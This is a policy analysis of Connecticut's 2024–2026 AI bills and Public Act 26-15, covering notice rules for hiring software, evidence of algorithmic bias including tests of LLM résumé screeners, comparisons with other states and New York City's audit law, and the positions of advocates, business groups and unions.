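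In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In it, he criticized Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a lawsuit might block one, and Marmor and her colleagues thought the administration might sue over Connecticut's.

In 2024, TechNet could present waiting for Washington as a way to get better standards. Because of these events, by the end of 2025 a state that waited might have ended up with no state or federal rules.

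### What Connecticut enacted in 2026

Maroney's next bill, SB 5, had the governor's support. CT Mirror (2026) describes a deal in which legislators added Lamont's proposals on children's use of social media and chatbots, and a plan for a regulatory sandbox. The Senate passed the bill 32–4 and the House passed it 131–17, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026).

Published accounts differ on when Lamont signed the bill. The official bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) dates the Senate vote to April 21, the House vote to May 1 and Lamont's signature to May 27. The bill became Public Act 26-15. Marmor and her colleagues give May 29 as the signing date. They also list some duties that are not in the enacted text, including explanations for rejected applicants, so it is safer for employers to check any summary against the act.

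Lamont said "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C." in *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). He was talking about giving parents more control over social media, but his office gave federal inaction as the reason for the whole law. O'Keefe's regional approach had not happened for AI in hiring, and the closest comparisons Marmor and her colleagues found were Colorado and California. Lamont's willingness to sign suggests that he had objected more to SB 2's breadth than to Connecticut acting before its neighbors, although the act also contained several things he wanted.

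The text of Public Act 26-15, as enacted by the Connecticut General Assembly, asks much less of the manufacturer with the résumé-ranking software than the 2025 committee bill did. From October 1, 2027, if the ranking is a substantial factor in hiring, the manufacturer must give applicants a written notice before it decides. The notice must state:

- that the company uses such a tool, and the tool's trade name
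- the tool's purpose and the kind of decision involved
- what categories of personal data the tool will analyze, where the data come from and how the tool will assess them
- how to contact the company

The employer must also tell applicants when they are interacting directly with a tool, such as an automated interviewer, unless it is obvious. The developer must give the employer the information it needs for these notices, or may agree by contract to take over the duties. Either company may withhold trade secrets if it says it is doing so and why.

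This is stronger than the 2025 committee bill in one respect, because applicants learn about the data before the decision, as AARP and CDT had wanted, and not only after a rejection.

The omissions are much larger. The act imposes no duty of reasonable care and does not require private companies to write risk programs or impact assessments. It gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation, to correct their data or to appeal. Its notice rules cover only employment decisions, such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, so the act does not require landlords or lenders to disclose that they use scoring software. State agencies face stricter rules and must publish an impact assessment at least 60 days before they start using AI they have bought.

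Only the attorney general can enforce the employment notices. For violations through the end of 2027, the office may give a company 60 days to fix the problem before suing. Under a rule that took effect earlier, on October 1, 2026, employers that file the advance notice of mass layoffs required by federal law must tell the state Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change.

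A company that hires in several states will still face rules that differ from state to state. In the table, the California and Colorado entries are based on Marmor and colleagues, and the Connecticut entries are based on the act.

| Rule for hiring software | California | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027 | January 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
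| Right to correct data | Yes | Yes, after an adverse decision | No |
| Appeal or human review | Employer must offer an appeal or a way to opt out | Yes | No |
| Risk assessment | Yes | No | No |

The differences seem manageable because none of these rules forbids what another requires. A company could build its process around California's rules and then adjust its notices for each state, though that would cost a small firm more than following one national rule.

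In March, while SB 5 was still in committee, CBIA's *AI, Data Privacy Bills Advance Despite Growing Concerns* (2026) supported the workforce programs but warned that other sections could impose "duplicative and burdensome" requirements, especially on small businesses. Maroney replaced the bill's text in April, so CBIA was not judging the final act. The act still lacks the exemption for small employers that CBIA sought in 2025. Even so, several House Republicans said it had addressed many of their worries about small businesses, probably because a notice costs much less to produce than an impact assessment.

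Technology trade groups got most of what they asked for in the debate over SB 2, since the final version of SB 5 drops the duties they had opposed. Unions did less well. In 2025 the Connecticut AFL-CIO wanted the state to bargain with its employees' unions over AI, and asked for a working group that gave public interests an equal voice with corporate ones. SB 5 at first barred the use of AI to "modify or impair" a collective bargaining agreement, but the final act does not. The act creates a working group that must recommend further AI legislation by February 2027. Two of its 16 voting seats are reserved for labor organizations and eight for representatives of industry and small business.

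## Algorithmic discrimination and whether existing law was enough

Supporters of SB 2 argued that AI systems discriminate in important decisions, that existing law misses much of this discrimination because people do not know that a system was used to judge them, and that the bill would fix the problem. They had good evidence of bias in particular systems and a strong argument that secrecy keeps cases out of court. Their claim that the bill would fix the problem was weaker, and civil rights and consumer groups were among those who doubted it.

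### The evidence of bias

Most of the examples the committee received in 2025 were several years old. The best documented concerned an algorithm that many hospitals used to choose patients for additional care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that it was biased against Black patients. As Consumer Reports (2025) told the committee, the algorithm was meant to predict who would become sickest, but it predicted whose care would cost the most. If one group receives less care for the same illness, that care costs less, and the algorithm rates the group's members as healthier than they are. This can happen even if the system has no data on race.

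Consumer Reports also cited a résumé screener that identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. Few women would meet either criterion. Its other examples were an English test that gave high scores to answers in German and a sepsis predictor that was barely better than chance. These two show that some tools don't work, which is a different problem from discrimination. SB 2's duty of care covered only discrimination, so a tool that misjudged everyone equally would have met it.

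EPIC listed wrongful denials of housing, medical coverage, jobs and loans. It relied on press reports, and the one about medical coverage described a lawsuit's claims, which a court had not yet tested.

Newer evidence on hiring is more mixed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as résumé screeners. They wrote pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively white. They gave each model one profile at a time, with a real entry-level job posting, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview. Every model judged 24,024 pairs. The table shows five of the results.

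| Model | Released | Difference in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 points in favor of white names |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 points in favor of Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 points in favor of Black names |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | No clear difference |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | No clear difference |

GPT-3.5-turbo's bias toward white names was larger than the 1.6-point gap that an earlier field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large companies. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black names, although two of those results are weak enough to be chance. The other four showed no clear difference. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favored women.

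The study included only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of a trend. It also used a single prompt, tested general-purpose models rather than commercial hiring products, and did not look at age or disability.

In May 2025 Senator Maroney told reporters there was evidence of algorithms treating "Black sounding" names unfavorably, according to CT Mirror. That was true of GPT-3.5-turbo, but by then newer models often favored those names instead. The argument for testing still holds, because rejecting a white applicant over a name is also discrimination. Two models from the same company, released four months apart, also behaved differently, so an employer can't assume it knows whether its software is biased or in which direction.

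Applicants can't guess that there is a gap either, because a gap of two percentage points changes the result for about two applicants in a hundred, and each of them sees only their own rejection.

### Whether discrimination law already covered it

Thierer told the committee that any algorithmic discrimination was "already flatly illegal" under state and federal civil rights laws. He wanted Connecticut to enforce those laws first and fill any gaps later. Supporters of the bill mostly agreed that existing law covered such discrimination. Consumer Reports wrote that existing laws "no doubt apply to AI products", but objected that cases are hard to bring because the systems are opaque and partly replace the human decision-makers whose intent a court could otherwise examine.

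Intent is the smaller obstacle because workers can bring a case without proving that an employer meant to discriminate. As the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) explained in 2024, they can begin by showing that the employer's selection practice had an adverse impact on a protected group for a specific job. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

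Secrecy is the larger problem. To show an adverse impact, an applicant needs to know how the tool treated other people, and is unlikely to ask without knowing that a tool was used. EPIC said that Connecticut residents had "no way to know" whether companies were using AI in these decisions. This seriously weakens Thierer's plan to wait for gaps to appear, because if victims cannot see the discrimination, few will complain, and the lack of complaints will make existing law look adequate.

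Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress argued that when a decision turns out to be discriminatory, nobody can tell whether the software or the person using it caused the discrimination, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of the testimony. She preferred to strengthen existing consumer and civil rights laws. But an employer is responsible for its hiring decisions whether the bias came from the recruiter or the software, and the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that civil rights laws generally apply whenever an impermissible factor influenced the outcome. January's point matters more for deciding whether the software's developer should share the blame. It also matters for SB 2, which applied only if the AI output altered the decision.

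The state agency that handles discrimination complaints did not think existing law was enough. Tanya Hughes, executive director of the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, strongly supported SB 2 and its safeguards. She asked only that the definition of algorithmic discrimination be changed to follow state law on places of public accommodation.

Lawsuits since then partly support both sides. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues note, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, but existing law can at least subject a developer to a class action. The case is also the first to challenge hiring algorithms so broadly, and it came years after such software became common, as one would expect if most applicants never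 learn enough to sue.

### New York City's attempt at disclosure

SB 2 would have required companies to tell people about AI systems used to evaluate them. New York City already had a similar rule for hiring. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that screen applicants with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates.

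In 2024, CDT cited a study of this law to the Connecticut committee. For the study, researchers at Cornell University, Consumer Reports and Data & Society had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

EPIC described this as "extremely low compliance", but the numbers are not enough to establish that, because employers that use no covered tool have nothing to post, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from employers that are breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the city's rules covered a tool only if its output was the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or one that overrode other conclusions. Each employer decided for itself whether its tool met that test.

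Some employers may have had nothing to post because they had stopped using the software. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some to avoid these tools altogether, even though the city had brought no enforcement actions. This supports the business groups' warnings about lost tools better than the surveys they cited in Connecticut do.

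A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller made it harder to blame the low numbers on employers that had stopped using AI. The audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said that job applicants often did not know AI tools were screening them, so the law had not solved the problem of secrecy more than two years after it took effect.

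A disclosure law can fail in this way if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and the enforcer rarely checks. Civil rights and consumer groups thought SB 2 had both weaknesses.

### A recruiter who approves everything

Suppose software recommends 20 of 400 applicants for interviews and a recruiter approves all 20 without reading the other résumés.

CDT warned that employers could escape the 2024 bill's "controlling factor" test by having a person rubber-stamp the system's output. Developers could escape it too, CDT noted, by putting a disclaimer in their marketing, and vendors almost always describe their systems as aids to human judgment already.

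The "substantial factor" test in the 2025 committee bill was harder to escape. It expressly included a recommendation used "as a basis" for a decision, which describes the recruiter's conduct well. EPIC still worried that companies would read this to mean the whole basis and avoid the bill by having a person rubber-stamp the results. That reading is strained, since the bill's wording was "a basis", not "the basis". But adding "in whole or in part", as EPIC proposed, would have settled the matter without any drawback.

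Consumer Reports found a more serious weakness in the requirement that the output "alters the outcome". The recruiter could claim that the same 20 people would have been chosen anyway, and the attorney general would have trouble proving otherwise. The Chamber of Progress made a similar point about separating humans from tools, but Consumer Reports drew the opposite conclusion and wanted a broader test. It proposed covering any factor that assists in a decision and is "capable of altering" the outcome, as Colorado's law did at the time. The state could then examine what the software could do instead of guessing what the recruiter would have done without it.

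### What a careful company could still get away with

The advocates also objected that, even where SB 2 applied, it required companies only to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whereas civil rights laws prohibit it. A company that had met its other duties under the bill could rely on a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. EPIC called this a "get-out-of-jail free" card. That overstated the protection, because the state could still present evidence of carelessness, and the presumption did not apply in lawsuits under other laws. The Connecticut Trial Lawyers Association, which supported the bill, called the clause preserving those lawsuits "essential".

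Consumer Reports argued more convincingly that courts should expect more testing for bias as it becomes cheaper and easier, which a flexible duty of care would allow. The presumption would work against this by letting a company point to the same paperwork every year. Consumer Reports also feared that lenient rulings under SB 2 would influence how judges read older civil rights laws, which the bill's protection for other lawsuits could not entirely prevent.

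Like the ACLU, CDT objected that companies did not have to fix the problems their impact assessments found. In 2024 it proposed barring companies from using a tool until those problems were fixed. The risk program in the 2025 committee bill included no such ban. SB 2 let companies assess themselves, but CDT wanted independent auditors, as in New York, because some vendors had published misleading assessments of their own products.

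CDT also objected to letting a single assessment cover "a comparable set" of systems, a provision that saved employers money. Federal rules are stricter about evidence that a hiring test is valid, and let an employer rely on a study of another job only if the main work is "substantially the same".

The bill's exemptions left out some of the people it was supposed to protect. Consumer Reports questioned why organizations covered by the health privacy law HIPAA should get special treatment, and why insurers should be exempt before the Insurance Commissioner had adopted comparable rules. The Senate's May 2025 amendment took health care out of the bill altogether, even though the hospital algorithm was the supporters' best example of bias.

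Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. CDT argued that a generalist office would be overburdened and wanted the human rights commission involved, because it knows discrimination law and complaints filed with it can lead to private lawsuits. EPIC thought companies would take the chance that they would never be caught. The city agency in New York did little enforcement, which supports both arguments but doesn't prove that Connecticut's attorney general would have done the same. Business groups strongly preferred a single enforcer. CBIA called employees' right to sue under SB 1484, a separate workplace bill, "dangerous".

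### "Unjustified" and "unlawful"

The 2024 bill defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" treatment or impact, and the 2025 bill changed "unjustified" to "unlawful". This change affected the argument about existing law more than either side acknowledged.

CDT objected in 2024 that neither the bill nor existing discrimination law defined "unjustified", so courts would have to work out its meaning. It also thought a special definition would suggest that discrimination by machine deserved different treatment. It recommended using "unlawful discrimination", as state law already defined it. The 2025 bill moved closer to that definition, but the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information found the 2025 wording too narrow and preferred the 2024 version.

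The Council stood to lose protections such as the one for limited proficiency in English, which the Connecticut General Assembly's 2024 text listed among the protected characteristics. Under that text, if an automated interviewer marked down people with limited English for a warehouse job that required little of it, the only question would have been whether the lower scores were justified. The 2025 text dropped the list and referred to classes protected under state or federal law, so the state would have had to show that the scores broke some other law, perhaps as discrimination by national origin.

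The new wording was clearer, but it also supported much of Thierer's argument, because it counted only unlawful results as algorithmic discrimination, and those were already illegal. The 2025 bill added a duty to look for discrimination before anyone complained, and information that would help people complain. This aim was more modest than banning a new kind of discrimination, and easier to defend because it did not depend on a gap in what civil rights law prohibited.

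### What the unions wanted

Discrimination rules do little to protect a worker whose employer uses AI to reorganize or eliminate a job without favoring any group. Ed Hawthorne, president of the Connecticut AFL-CIO, asked for workers to have a say in how employers develop and use AI. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, he wanted the state to be required to bargain with state employee unions over the use of AI in public work. He also asked for a labor-management committee to oversee AI training for state employees.

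AFSCME Council 4, which represents 30,000 workers, and the teachers' union AFT endorsed his proposals. AFT also wanted narrower exemptions and a private right of action.

Bargaining would have avoided some of the bill's weaknesses, because a union can ask about a system before managers buy it and does not have to prove that the system altered a particular decision. The proposal complemented the discrimination rules but could not have replaced them, because it covered unionized state employees and would have done nothing for job applicants, tenants or most private-sector workers.

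In 2025 the unions could also pursue their demands through SB 1484, which the Labor and Public Employees Committee approved 9–4 on a party-line vote. CBIA, which opposed the bill, said it would make AI use subject to mandatory bargaining for public employees and let workers sue over violations. Hawthorne hoped legislators would combine their AI proposals into one bill. That might have given labor's demands a better chance, or given opponents another reason to reject SB 2.

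### From a duty to prevent discrimination to a rule about excuses

The amendment that won Republican votes in May 2025 removed the term "algorithmic discrimination" and the duty to guard against it from SB 2. Paul Cicarella, the committee's senior Republican senator, said the revised bill kept significant consumer protections while limiting companies' exposure to litigation, CT Mirror reported.

Senator Gary Winfield voted for the bill but said it had "a glaring hole in it". He said, "I just hope we don't break too many people's lives." The deleted provision had been important to him and to other members of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus.

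Deleting the term "algorithmic discrimination" did not make any discrimination legal, because the 2025 definition covered only discrimination that was already illegal. But Winfield was right about the practical loss, since companies would no longer have had to check their systems for bias. Rejected applicants would still have received notices and explanations about their own cases, but these would not have shown how the software treated everyone else.

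CBIA could accept a simpler rule: it supported the statement in Governor Lamont's competing bill, SB 1249, that AI cannot justify discrimination.

Connecticut enacted a similar rule in 2026, which took effect on October 1. Under Public Act 26-15, an employer's use of automated technology in employment decisions "shall not be a defense against a complaint alleging a discriminatory practice".

The act also lets the human rights commission or a court consider evidence of testing for bias, including its "quality, efficacy, recency and scope", the results, and how the employer responded to them. This avoids two of the advocates' objections to SB 2. Testing counts as evidence but creates no presumption in the employer's favor, and an employer that found a problem and ignored it could have its own test results used against it. However, the act does not require private employers to test, and some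 may decide it is safer not to know whether their systems are biased.

The rule is also narrow. It is part of the state's employment discrimination statutes, so it does not apply to landlords or lenders. The sentence about defenses refers only to employers, although employment agencies are still forbidden to discriminate. From October 2027, job applicants will receive a notice naming the tool and describing the data it uses. The notice will give them a reason to ask questions, but they will still need a lawsuit or an investigation to find out how the tool scored other applicants.
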